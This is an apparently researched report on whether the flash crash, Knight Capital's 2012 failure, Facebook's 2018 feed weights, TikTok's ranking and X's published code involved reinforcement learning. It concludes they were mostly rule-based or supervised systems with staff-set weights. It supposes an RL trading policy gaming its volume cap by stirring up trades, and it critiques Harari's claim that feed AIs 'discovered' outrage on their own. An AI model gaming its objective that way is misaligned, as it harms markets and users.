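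Other researchers questioned the seller's part. The market data company Nanex argued that Waddell & Reed never submitted orders priced to trade at once. If so, the program waited for buyers and did not push the price down. But Menkveld and Yueshen studied the program's trades and found that about half of its orders were market orders, which execute immediately. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* instead points to a breakdown in arbitrage between markets. Arbitrageurs normally buy in whichever market is cheaper and sell in the other, which gives a seller of E-minis access to buyers in the share market. Menkveld and Yueshen present evidence, which they call suggestive, that this link broke down and left the seller dependent on the few buyers in the E-mini market.

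This kind of crash may not require automation. Kyle and Obizhaeva compare the 2010 sale with older cases, including one three days after the stock market crash of October 1987. Futures prices fell by 20% at the opening that day, and the CFTC later identified large sell orders that traders had executed at that moment. The authors cited here disagree about why the market failed to absorb a large sale, but none of their explanations requires a program to have learned anything.

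### The spoofing case

In April 2015, US authorities identified a new suspect in the flash crash, London day trader Navinder Singh Sarao. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel, to give other traders a false impression of supply or demand. The CFTC's complaint (2015) describes a "layering" program that typically placed four to six exceptionally large sell orders at once, each one price level apart. The futures industry association FIA (2015) reported that Sarao used modified commercial software and also entered orders by hand.

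The CFTC alleged in *Release Number 7156-15* that Sarao's program ran for more than two hours immediately before the crash and put close to $200 million of downward pressure on the price. According to the criminal complaint, as quoted by the brokerage Themis Trading, his offers made up 20 to 29% of all sell orders waiting in the E-mini market while the program ran. Over the day he modified orders for more than 20 million contracts, while the rest of the market modified fewer than 19 million.

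The timing makes it hard to treat Sarao as the main cause. His layering ended at 2:40 p.m. Eastern time (1:40 p.m. in Chicago), one minute before the steepest part of the fall began. His orders may well have left the market more fragile, and the authorities mostly claimed no more than that. The economist Terrence Hendershott, whose expert declaration appears in FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*, said that the program "contributed to the overall Order Book imbalances" before the crash. The legal commentary in FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* calls the claim that Sarao caused the crash unsupported.

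In 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, according to the CFTC's *Release Number 7486-16*. The plea establishes that he deceived other traders, but not how much of the crash he caused. The complaint describes software that placed orders in a fixed pattern designed to mislead people. The deception was Sarao's idea, and nothing in the authorities' descriptions suggests that a program found it by trial and error.

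### What the other firms' programs were

Investigators know far more about the sell program than about any other program in the market that afternoon. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a post on the blog Can Turtles Fly, preserves a New York Times report that Barclays Capital supplied the algorithm and that the seller, Waddell & Reed, set its parameters. A plain formula can contain numbers that reinforcement learning chose, as Meta's system for advertising bids shows, but here the seller chose them. In *The Telltale Trade*, the trade journalist Rob Daly called the program "an unsophisticated volume-driven algorithm", which seems fair.

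The public evidence on the high-frequency traders consists of their trades, which do not show how a firm made its decisions. Some firms may have used models fitted to past prices, and others may have used rules written by their programmers. The stable pattern that Kirilenko and colleagues found is consistent with both, because a model that a firm trained in April and did not update in May would also have behaved on 6 May as it had on 3 May. Their high-frequency category also covers many accounts, and the firms behind them may have used different methods.

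In documents from 2010, the word "algorithm" did not imply learning. A paper from that year by CME Group, the exchange's parent company, defines an algorithm as "any pre-defined step-by-step process used to accomplish a task". This definition helps in interpreting the word in other documents from that year, but it is not evidence about any particular firm's software.

### Knight Capital's order router

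Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order settling its case against the firm, traces the failure to a series of ordinary software decisions made over nine years.

Knight used a router that took a customer's order (the parent) and sent smaller orders (the children) to exchanges until the parent was filled. An old router function, Power Peg, used a counter to add up the shares bought or sold and stopped sending child orders when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move. If switched on, Power Peg would now keep sending child orders after the parent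 order was complete.

In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg, an old function in the router. They reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, to activate the new code. This was safe only if the old code was gone. The router ran on eight servers, and a technician copied the new code to only seven. Knight did not require a second person to check, and nobody noticed that the eighth server still had Power Peg on it.

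When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the same flag started Power Peg on the eighth server. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the code sent orders for 100 at a time, the counter would have stopped it after ten orders. Without the counter, the server kept sending orders for shares that the customer already had.

In about 45 minutes, the router tried to fill 212 customer orders and traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. According to the SEC's press release (2013), it sent more than 4 million orders, or about 19,000 for each customer order and 1,500 a second. (The settlement order gives "millions" of orders and 4 million executions, or completed trades. Orders and executions are counted separately because an exchange can fill one order in several parts or not at all.) Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had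 not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. Getting out of these positions cost the firm more than $460 million.

Knight received a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 a.m., one of its internal systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". The emails correctly identified the fault and the system it was in, but the SEC notes that Knight had not designed them as alerts and that staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

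Knight's staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it. With the router still connected to the market, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, presumably because they suspected the newest change. Flagged orders on those servers then started Power Peg too. No automatic limit stopped the trading. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the router. The screen managers could use to monitor the positions did not display the limits and lagged when volume was high.

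A system that learns needs some record of what its actions led to. Power Peg lacked even the simplest one, the number of shares already traded. Another part of Knight's order system registered that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router, which the press release describes as "unable to recognize when orders had been filled". The router repeated one action millions of times because it received no results, unlike the boat in OpenAI's racing game, which went wrong by responding to its score.

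Waddell & Reed's program measured the market's volume every minute and adjusted its sales to 9% of that volume. It responded to feedback, as a thermostat does, but it did not learn, because no trading result could change the 9% figure.

### How the two events came to stand for learned optimisers

| Component | Date | Class | Confidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waddell & Reed's sell program | 6 May 2010 | Rule-based system | High | CFTC and SEC |
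| High-frequency traders' programs | 6 May 2010 | Cannot be determined | None | Trading records only |
| Automatic pauses in share trading | 6 May 2010 | Rule-based system | Medium | CFTC and SEC, from interviews |
| Sarao's layering program | 6 May 2010 | Rule-based system | Medium | CFTC |
| Knight's order router | 1 August 2012 | Rule-based system | High | SEC |

Explicit claims that either event involved reinforcement learning are hard to find. The SEC's findings on Knight and the official summary of the flash crash contain none. The journalists and academics who argued about the crash wrote of algorithms, automated selling and high-frequency trading. Some later sources use broader categories. For example, the AI Incident Database uses the term "AI system" for the flash crash, and a Future of Life Institute article about autonomous trading agents includes Knight.

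The institute's account also differs from the SEC's findings. It puts the loss about $20 million lower, and the software it calls testing software was Power Peg, a retired part of Knight's live system. The SEC's order does describe a mistake with test data at Knight, but this happened in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using data from a weekend disaster drill after the market opened on Monday. The mistake cost the firm nearly $7.5 million.

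People probably came to associate these events with learned optimisers mostly because of where the events are discussed. A reader who finds Knight in an article about autonomous agents, or the flash crash in a database beside failures of trained models, will reasonably assume that the systems involved were of the same kind. A change in the everyday meaning of "algorithm" adds to the confusion. In 2010 an exchange could define an algorithm as any step-by-step process, but many people now take the word to mean a system that has learned from data.

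The flash crash also resembles the boat race in that a program met a target that left out something people cared about, since Waddell & Reed left price out of the instructions. But the harm came about differently. A trading policy trained with RL to sell as many contracts as possible, under the same cap of 9% of volume, might learn over many training runs to buy and resell contracts, which increases the market's volume and so raises its own cap. It would then stir up trading because doing so had let it sell more in training. The 2010 program may also have stirred up trading and sold faster as a result, and a chart of prices and volumes could look the same in both cases. However, that program had no means of comparing one way of selling with another.

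Both events are better evidence about the risks of speed and missing limits than about reinforcement learning. The SEC concluded from the Knight case that automated trading can turn a manageable error into an extreme event when a firm lacks adequate controls. It listed some simple controls, such as having a second person check the installation or comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That comparison would catch a router sending too many orders, whether a programmer had written its rule or a learning algorithm had found it.

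## Facebook's News Feed after 2018: supervised predictions and weights set by staff

Unlike Knight's order router, Facebook's News Feed learned from data. The feed is the personalised scroll of friends' posts and news links where people spend most of their time on Facebook. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that the feed would favour posts that got friends and family interacting. The company called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Staff soon warned that the change had made the platform angrier, and some writers have since said that the feed learned on its own that outrage keeps people online.

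Zuckerberg's stated reason for the change was users' well-being, since research suggested that passively watching videos was worse for people than talking to friends. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article drawing on internal documents, describes a second reason. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* dates the plan to December 2017, when the company decided to give different kinds of interaction different point values.

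### The formula

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay reconstructs how MSI ranking worked. It used the weighted sum of predictions described earlier, with a probability p for each kind of interaction, such as a like or a comment, and a weight w that staff had chosen. A factor a adjusted the total for the user's closeness to the poster:

score = a × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ)

The feed showed posts roughly in order of score. The system was supervised ranking with hand-set weights. Reinforcement learning can tune such weights, as it did in the short-video app described earlier, but Facebook's internal documents record staff arguing over individual weights. The company did use RL in a separate system for notifications.

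Narayanan sees the factor a, which staff set by hand to favor friends' posts, as an attempt to resist ranking by engagement alone. If people engaged more with their friends' posts, the model would learn this from the data anyway, so the factor matters only when it overrides the model's predictions.

The real formula must have been more complicated. According to internal documents, the average post scored a few hundred, which a short list of probabilities with weights between 1 and 30 could not reach without large multipliers or further terms. One further term, "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if the algorithm calculated that people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. As Hagey and Horwitz describe it, this term was a forecast of what people would do with the post, which fits a supervised model with a later outcome as its label, although full RL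 also gives credit for later events.

### The weights and their history

In the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) traced the weight on emoji reactions through the internal documents. The following history combines their findings with the other accounts, and a like counts as 1 throughout.

| Date | Weights | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Each emoji reaction, including "angry": 5 | Merrill and Oremus |
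| 2018, original MSI points | Reaction or reshare without text: 5. Significant comment, message or reshare: 30 | Hagey and Horwitz |
| 2018, first cut | Each emoji reaction: 4 | Merrill and Oremus |
| First half of 2020 | Reshare: 1.5. Comments stay high | Knight First Amendment Institute |
| 2020, before September | Each emoji reaction: 1.5 | Merrill and Oremus |
| September 2020 | "Angry": 0. "Love" and "sad": 2 | Merrill and Oremus |

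In 2017, Facebook told the news site Mashable that it weighted reactions "a little more than likes", but it actually weighted them five times as much. Staff often gave new features a high weight so that people would use them. The weight for live video could reach 600, and the company capped it at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021.

All five new reactions had the higher weight, though many people remember it as a bonus for anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* fairly objected to the Washington Post's headline on these grounds. According to a 2020 document, users clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times, so far more of the extra points went to love. But by 2019 Facebook's data scientists had found angry reactions "much more frequent" on misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content.

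### Two posts, scored

Suppose a village has repaired its footbridge, and two equally close friends of a Facebook user post about it. One shares a photo and thanks the volunteers. The other writes that the money was wasted and that anyone who supported the repair is a fool. The percentages below are invented predictions of what the user will do with each post.

| Interaction | Calm post | Provocative post | Equal weights | 2018 weights | Late 2020 weights |
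|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 12% | 4% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Love" | 2% | 0% | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| "Angry" | 0% | 3% | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Reshare without text | 1% | 2% | 1 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Comment | 1% | 3% | 1 | 30 | 15 |

The equal weights are only a baseline, not a formula Facebook used. The late 2020 column is based on the assumptions that reshares still counted 1.5 and that a comment counted 15, as a single-character comment had before staff stopped counting such comments that year.

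With equal weights the calm post wins by 0.16 to 0.12, because the reader is more likely to respond to it. With the 2018 weights the order reverses:

calm post: 0.12 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 + 0.01 × 5 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.57

provocative post: 0.04 × 1 + 0.03 × 5 + 0.02 × 5 + 0.03 × 30 = 1.19

The order changed because staff gave a comment thirty times the weight of a like. The model's predictions are the same in both cases. Nobody retrained it, and it received no reward for putting the provocative post first.

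Here too, the provocative post wins without the points for anger. It still scores 1.04, of which 0.90 comes from comments. It also wins with the late 2020 weights, by 0.52 to about 0.33. If staff kept the other late 2020 weights unchanged, they would have to cut the comment weight to about 5 for the calm post to come first.

Narayanan suspects that the real feed had a problem of this kind. After Facebook cut the weight on reshares, comments counted far more than anything else, and divisive posts reliably attract comments. He thinks the 2020 fix may therefore have backfired, but says nobody can be sure without more internal documents.

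### What Facebook's researchers found

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed post about things "almost all white people are guilty of", which had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had a stake in the ranking, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook data scientists cited his complaint in a memo about "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

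Political parties in several countries gave Facebook's researchers similar accounts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. In Spain, parties said they tried not to attack their opponents harshly but that "you use what works". These are self-reports, and a party has good reason to blame Facebook for its own tone. The finding that insults and threats on public Spanish political pages rose by 43% is even weaker evidence, because the period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017.

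The parties' accounts describe trial-and-error learning by the people who wrote the posts, not the ranker. These people tried different tones, saw which ones spread and produced more of the same. The ranker could keep making accurate predictions while the posts grew nastier.

A 2019 report that Nieman Lab (2021) summarised found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns. Facebook's own researchers reported that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares. Both findings could have arisen without MSI, simply because people like to argue about such things. The tests in which staff changed the formula are better evidence of its effect.

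Time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. Users also found posts from close friends more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. Yet many users said in the company's surveys that summer that their feeds had got worse.

### What happened when staff cut the weights

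In spring 2020 Facebook reduced the downstream MSI term for posts about civic matters and health, after early tests showed that doing so reduced the spread of false content. It was also making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed going further. By her account, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

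The clearest result came that September, when staff set the weight on angry reactions to zero. Company data scientists found that users then got less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity level did not change. Staff had been proposing such a cut since July 2019. Other weights changed at about the same time, so the cut may not explain all of the improvement.

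Another safeguard let Facebook halve the score of a post it judged harmful. This worked for a post with a score of 300, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. A few reached a billion, and those posts stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.

Meta (Facebook until October 2021) defended the ranking change. Spokesman Andy Stone said that it was not "the source of the world's divisions" and that these had been growing for decades. Another spokesperson, Dani Lever, said MSI was meant to favour posts that start conversations between family and friends. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit "any optimization" and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage. The researchers had said that the weights favoured angry posts, a narrower charge than the one Stone denied.

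Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, argue that platforms do not rank by engagement alone. Some of them worked on policy at Instagram, which Meta also owns. They point out that Facebook asks users whether a post was worth their time and uses the answers in its ranking. This changes what the feed favours, but a model that predicts survey answers is still a supervised model, like one that predicts comments.

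### Evidence from the 2025 and 2026 court cases

Recent lawsuits have made more of Meta's internal documents public. In late 2025, plaintiffs suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube filed 5,807 pages of material. Politico's *Court filing alleges staff at social media giants compared their platforms* reports that four experts who had examined internal documents concluded that the companies knew their platforms were addictive and still put engagement before safety. *Zuckerberg confronted with Meta files on teen use in social-media trial* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that in February 2026 lawyers showed Zuckerberg company records of his drive to increase the time teenagers spent on Instagram and Facebook.

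OPB's *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* (2026) reports that a group of US states accused Meta of designing both platforms to keep young users scrolling, in a federal trial that began in August 2026. Some of the features at issue in such disputes need no learning. Egypt Independent describes an internal proposal, which the company did not carry out, to audit video autoplay, notifications of likes and "endless scroll". A feed that put the newest post first could have all of these.

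In OPB's *Meta heads to court in a landmark trial about kids* (2026), the law professor Stuart Benjamin doubted that a court could separate claims about an endless feed from claims about the addictive posts in it. An investigator has similar difficulty telling whether a teenager scrolls until 2 a.m. because of the ranker, the endless feed or both. A company target for time spent doesn't show how the ranker was trained.

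### The feed as an agent that discovered outrage

The best-known account of the feed as an agent comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, author of *Nexus* (2024). In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about the book, Harari says that "the AIs discovered" that spreading hate, fear and greed was the easiest way to increase engagement. He adds that "Nobody instructed the AIs to spread hatred and outrage". Harari does not mention reinforcement learning (RL), so citing the interview as a claim about RL would be wrong. But he describes a system that receives a goal and discovers how to reach it, which is close to how people usually explain RL.

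His main example in *Nexus* is Myanmar, where Facebook carried a great deal of hate speech against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, before and during the mass violence against them. Monday Morning Memo's *Facebook algorithms what they do* quotes the book's claim that the algorithms could have recommended sermons on compassion but "decided to spread hate-filled conspiracy theories". Martin (2026), in *AI futures*, retells the story more dramatically, as a case in which the algorithms "went rogue".

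It is hard to explain Myanmar by the 2018 change because of the dates. A review of *Nexus* in the Taipei Times (2024) places Harari's example in 2016 and 2017, before MSI existed. The five-point weight on reactions dates only from 2017. Narayanan writes that machine learning had replaced Facebook's hand-written EdgeRank formula some time before MSI, so the ranker in Myanmar was probably supervised. However, the documents behind the table of weights mostly describe a later system.

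Harari anticipates the objection that engineers and executives were responsible, and replies that algorithms "can learn by themselves things that no human engineer programmed" (quoted in Bajaj, *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*). This is true of a supervised ranker. No engineer at Facebook had to write a rule that insults attract comments, because the model could learn this from the log. Hao (2021) describes this simpler mechanism in *Facebook's AI algorithms make misinformation & hate speech hard to uproot*, where she writes that models that maximise engagement favour controversy because "people just like outrageous stuff".

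The words "discovered" and "decided" again suggest a system that tried something and noticed the result. A supervised ranker predicts comments on a hateful post because people commented on similar posts before. It would predict them just as well if staff gave comments a negative weight, which would push the post down.

Facebook did experiment on users. In 2012 researchers changed the emotional tone of the posts in some users' feeds to see whether the tone of those users' own posts would change too. In other experiments, staff showed some people more often to randomly chosen friends and checked whether the pairs stayed in closer contact. But staff designed these tests and interpreted the results, though a company that keeps whatever raises engagement is also running a slow learning loop.

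Harari's claim that the outcome was "unanticipated" is also only partly right. Executives may well not have anticipated what happened in Myanmar in 2016. But an employee warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague answered, "It's possible." By April 2020, when Zuckerberg declined to extend the downstream MSI cut, the company had more than a year of its own research on the problem.

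*Nexus* itself contains another explanation for part of what happened in Myanmar. In 2015 six of the country's ten most popular Facebook websites were legitimate media. In 2016 Facebook introduced a programme there called Instant Articles, which paid publishers according to clicks and views. By 2018 all of the top ten published fake news or clickbait. If Facebook was paying by the click, publishers had a reason to post clickbait whether or not its ranker experimented. *Are you outraged yet*, Literary Review's review of a book by the journalist Max Fisher, traces hostility to the Rohingya to the early 20th century.

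Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) covers feed ranking, group recommendations, content moderation and the Myanmar military's own part in spreading hatred, which need to be assessed separately.

| Component | Date | Class | Confidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Feed ranking | 2018 to 2020 | Supervised ranking, hand-set weights | High | Internal documents, Facebook's descriptions |
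| News Feed ranking in Myanmar | 2016 to 2017 | Supervised ranking | Medium | Knight First Amendment Institute, on the system before MSI |
| Group recommendations in Myanmar | 2016 to 2017 | Cannot be determined | None | Accounts of effects only |
| News Feed ranking | 2026 | Cannot be determined | None | Court evidence on goals and features |

### Who made the choice, and what would repair it

From 2018 to 2020, staff and executives made the consequential choice when they set weights that counted an argument in the comments as a meaningful interaction. Executives kept those weights after researchers reported the effects. The model supplied predictions, and its predictions that divisive posts would attract comments were probably accurate. A more accurate model might have made the feed worse by more reliably finding posts that start arguments.

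The News Feed was therefore simpler to fix than a system trained by reinforcement learning. An RL policy that had learned to provoke people would need a new reward and more training, because the old reward would have shaped the policy itself. Facebook staff could produce a different feed from the same predictions by changing a number in the formula. They could also cap scores so that halving a post's score would have an effect.

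Choosing the right weight is harder. The two invented posts show that cutting one weight can leave another with the same effect, and publishers will adapt to whatever the new formula favours. Staff can also add a prediction of harm. In early 2021 Facebook asked users which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained models on the answers to rank the bad ones lower. The first version that worked reduced objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, and Facebook released a weaker version instead.

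## TikTok and X: what published formulas and code show

TikTok's scoring formula, like many details of Facebook's, became public through a leak. Twitter, now X, has published parts of its ranking code several times since 2023. Like Facebook, both platforms have used a model to predict what a user will do with each item, then multiplied each prediction by a weight and added up the results. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, has also described a system that updates its models within minutes, which is easy to mistake for reinforcement learning.

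### TikTok's formula

The New York Times columnist Ben Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, reported in December 2021 on an internal document for TikTok employees. It contained this formula for scoring a video:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

The Times did not define the terms, and other outlets interpreted them differently. Gizmodo took them to be facts about the video, such as its number of likes and comments. *What Makes TikTok Tick*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, took P to be the predicted probability that a particular user will take a given action, E to be an estimate of how long that user will watch, and V to be the value of that action to TikTok. DeepLearning.AI's reading is more likely, because if P were a video's like count and V a fixed number, every user would get the same ranking.

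On this reading, the formula describes supervised ranking. All four terms concern what the user does with the video on offer, not whether the user comes back later. "Long-term user value" was one of the document's four stated goals, but a goal is weak evidence of how a company trains its models. The full formula might include a term for return visits. According to We Got This Covered, the document called the published version "highly simplified" and said the real one was "much more complicated" but followed the same logic.

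The document also mentioned a "forced recommendation". *Tiktok algorithm explained leak how it works* (2021) quotes the reason for it, which is that a user who kept getting the same kind of video "would quickly get bored and close the app". That is a reason for variety, but the passage does not show whether TikTok also learned from the results, so this may not have been exploration.

### Monolith and learning within minutes

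Many users think TikTok learns what holds their attention while they scroll. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022), a paper by ByteDance engineers, describes a recommendation system that keeps training after its release. Such a system can give users that impression without any reinforcement learning.

1. The system shows a user an item and stores the features, which are the facts about the user, the item and the moment that the model used.
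2. A log records what the user does, such as clicking on the item or liking it.
3. A program called a joiner matches the action to the stored features, which produces a training example: a description x with a label y.
4. Training compares the model's prediction with the label and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error.
5. At intervals of a few minutes or less, the system copies the changed parameters to the servers that make recommendations.

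This is ordinary supervised learning on a fast schedule. Most of the parameters are embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent one user, item or other feature. Only a small share of them change in any minute, so the system copies just those. Copying the whole model each time would be impractical because it usually takes up several terabytes. Once a day, the system updates the network that all users share, since those parameters change slowly.

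A user may buy an item days after seeing it, so the joiner keeps older features on disk until the action comes in. The purchase then becomes the label for the original showing, and training on this delayed label is still supervised learning.

The way the system samples its training data could also mislead an investigator who is looking for propensities. Most items that people see get no response, so the system discards many of these negative examples before training and later corrects for having done so. Suppose 1,000 showings lead to 10 clicks, and the system keeps all 10 clicks but only 99 of the 990 showings without one. The click rate in the training data is then about 9%. Multiplying the odds of 10 to 99 by one tenth, the share of negatives kept, restores the true odds of 10 to 990, a click rate of 1%. This correction uses the probability of keeping an example for training, whereas a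 propensity is the probability of showing the item.

Liu and colleagues measured the system's prediction accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. On a public set of advertising data, AUC was 79.43% without updates, 79.66% with updates every five hours, and 79.80% with updates about every half hour. In a week-long live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, the daily improvement in AUC from online training ranged from 14 to 18%. These results do not show whether people spent longer on an app.

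### Why it looks like an agent

Suppose a viewer has a 30% predicted chance of finishing a football clip and a 20% chance of finishing a baking video. The feed has a rule against showing too many football clips in a row, so she gets two baking videos, and she finishes both. After each video, a simple supervised model could update its prediction p like this:

z ← z + 0.5 × (y − p), where p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

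Here z is the model's raw score, and y is 1 if she finished the video and 0 if not. The step size of 0.5 is invented, and the example treats all baking videos alike. The prediction rises from 20% to 27% after the first video and to 35% after the second. Baking now ranks above football, so the feed fills with baking videos. If she abandons the next one, the prediction drops to 31%, still slightly ahead of football.

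A variety rule let the first baking videos through, training corrected a prediction that was too low, and the ranker sorted by the new predictions. To the viewer, the app seems to have tried a new subject on her, noticed that it worked and shown her more of it. The engineers' description, that the model can "interactively adapt itself according to a user's feedback in realtime", is accurate but could easily mislead.

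The label also doesn't depend on what the viewer does after the video. If she finishes the second baking video, its label is 1 whether she then stays for another hour or closes the app. Full RL would credit the video with the extra hour.

Liu and colleagues describe no reward, discount factor or deliberate experiment. They mention short videos as a use for such systems, but the only product they say runs Monolith is BytePlus Recommend, a ByteDance product for other businesses. TikTok plausibly used something similar in 2022, but the paper does not establish this. It also does not rule out RL in parts of TikTok it does not cover, such as candidate generation.

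### X's code from 2023 to 2026

X's releases differ a great deal in how much they disclose.

| Release | Predicted outcomes | Weights disclosed | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Likes, retweets, replies, negative feedback, reports and others | Yes, separately from the code | None described |
| September 2025 | For notifications, opening and engaging; the feed's are not in X's summary | Not in X's summary | None described |
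| January 2026 | Likes, replies, blocks and others | No | None described |
| May 2026 | Fifteen actions | Not in X's summary | None described |
| August 2026 | About sixty | Yes | A boost for small accounts, with an optional bandit |

Public descriptions of the releases mention neither a discounted return nor logged propensities. That is good evidence that the main ranker does not use reinforcement learning, though a summary can easily leave out a small experiment.

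Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, called the 2023 system "a standard engagement prediction algorithm". Its models learned from how users had engaged with earlier tweets, and a formula added up their weighted predictions. *X just open sourced its algorithm* gives two of the weights, about −369 for reporting a tweet and +75 for a reply that the tweet's author engages with. The post describes its source as a leaked file, but Narayanan explains that Twitter published the weights itself. Staff kept the weights outside the code because they needed to adjust them often.

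Narayanan saw no sign that the formula counted people pausing on a tweet as they scrolled. *Insights into Twitter Recommendation System* (2023) found one related signal, whether a user opened a tweet's conversation and stayed for at least two minutes. The code also contained rules unrelated to predictions. According to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, a paying subscriber's tweet could have its score doubled for people who did not follow the subscriber and quadrupled for those who did.

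X updated the same repository in September 2025. Social Media Today overlooked this update when it complained that the company had never made one. X still listed a "heavy ranker", a neural network that scored posts, as one of the main signals for choosing them. A separate model predicted whether people would open and engage with notifications. By Musk's account, the feed became "purely AI" two months later, so this code was also soon out of date.

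The system X published in January 2026 has a new ranker called Phoenix. X describes it as a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, with code adapted from Grok-1, a model from Musk's company xAI. Companies often use RL to train chatbots, but adapting a network's design does not mean using the same training method. Phoenix predicts the probability of each kind of engagement, and the system again combines the predictions in a weighted sum.

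In May, X listed the fifteen actions. Eleven are broadly positive: liking, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking, visiting a profile, watching a video, enlarging a photo, sharing, lingering and following the author. The other four, which have negative weights, are marking a post as not interesting, blocking its author, muting its author and reporting the post.

Phoenix can also seem to learn without training. It takes the user's recent engagement history as an input, so a few likes can change its predictions even if its parameters stay the same. A feed that adapts within one session may be using online training, a fixed model with fresh inputs, or both.

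### The August 2026 release

X's largest code release came on 13 August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code, counts about sixty predictions. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying a post's link 20 and a report −234. Each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004. If two people follow each other, the reply weight for their original posts rises to 20, which resembles Facebook's hand-set factor for friends.

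These figures led people to claim that one report cancels 468 likes, since 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. The blogger points out that the weights apply to the predicted chances that one viewer will like or report a post, not to counts of likes and reports. If the model gives a viewer a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the like term adds 0.05 to the score and the report term subtracts about 0.02.

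After computing the sum, the system applies rules that lower some scores. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. An author's second post in the feed keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps about 44%, and later posts keep less, down to a minimum of 25%. X's claim to have eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" therefore refers to the model's inputs. Staff still set the weights in the sum and wrote the rules applied after it.

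One of those rules comes close to exploration. The system can raise the score of a post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, towards the scores of posts ranked about 15th or 16th. The post can then collect responses it might never have had otherwise, but the rule by itself does not learn which posts to raise.

The published code includes an optional bandit, which is off by default. For each eligible post, it keeps a range of plausible values for its like rate, draws one at random and picks the post with the highest draw. A post that few people have seen has a wide range, so it sometimes wins even if its average is lower. As more people respond, the range narrows and the choice depends more on the evidence. The bandit would have a horizon of one step and would choose only one candidate in the feed.

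### What the code cannot show

The default setting in X's public repository may not be the live one. If X had switched the bandit on for some users, the repository might look the same. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August release, lists other gaps, including Phoenix's live parameters, the advertising auction, how each user's action history is built, and several cutoffs that X blanked out.

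Earlier releases had larger gaps. In 2023, Twitter published training code for its ranker but withheld the trained models and the data for privacy reasons. It also left out the training code for most of the models that detect rule-breaking tweets. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* points out that the January 2026 release omitted the weights, so readers could learn that a block counted against a post but not by how much. Bessi (2026) explains in *xAI* that people could read the code but not run it until May, when X made it runnable, though only with a miniature model.

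Missing data may matter more than missing code. The Knight First Amendment Institute article argues that two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets. If a ranker favoured hostile posts, the code may show that replies had a high weight, but only the data can show which posts the model rated as likely to get replies. Knowing a multiplier is also not enough to work out its effect, because doubling a subscriber's score could increase their audience by much more or much less than a factor of two, depending on how people respond.

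Soon after the 2023 release, Twitter deleted a section of the code that measured how often the feed showed tweets from particular groups of users, according to posts that CSMaP collected. Because published code can be removed, an investigator should note the exact version of a repository, not just its name.

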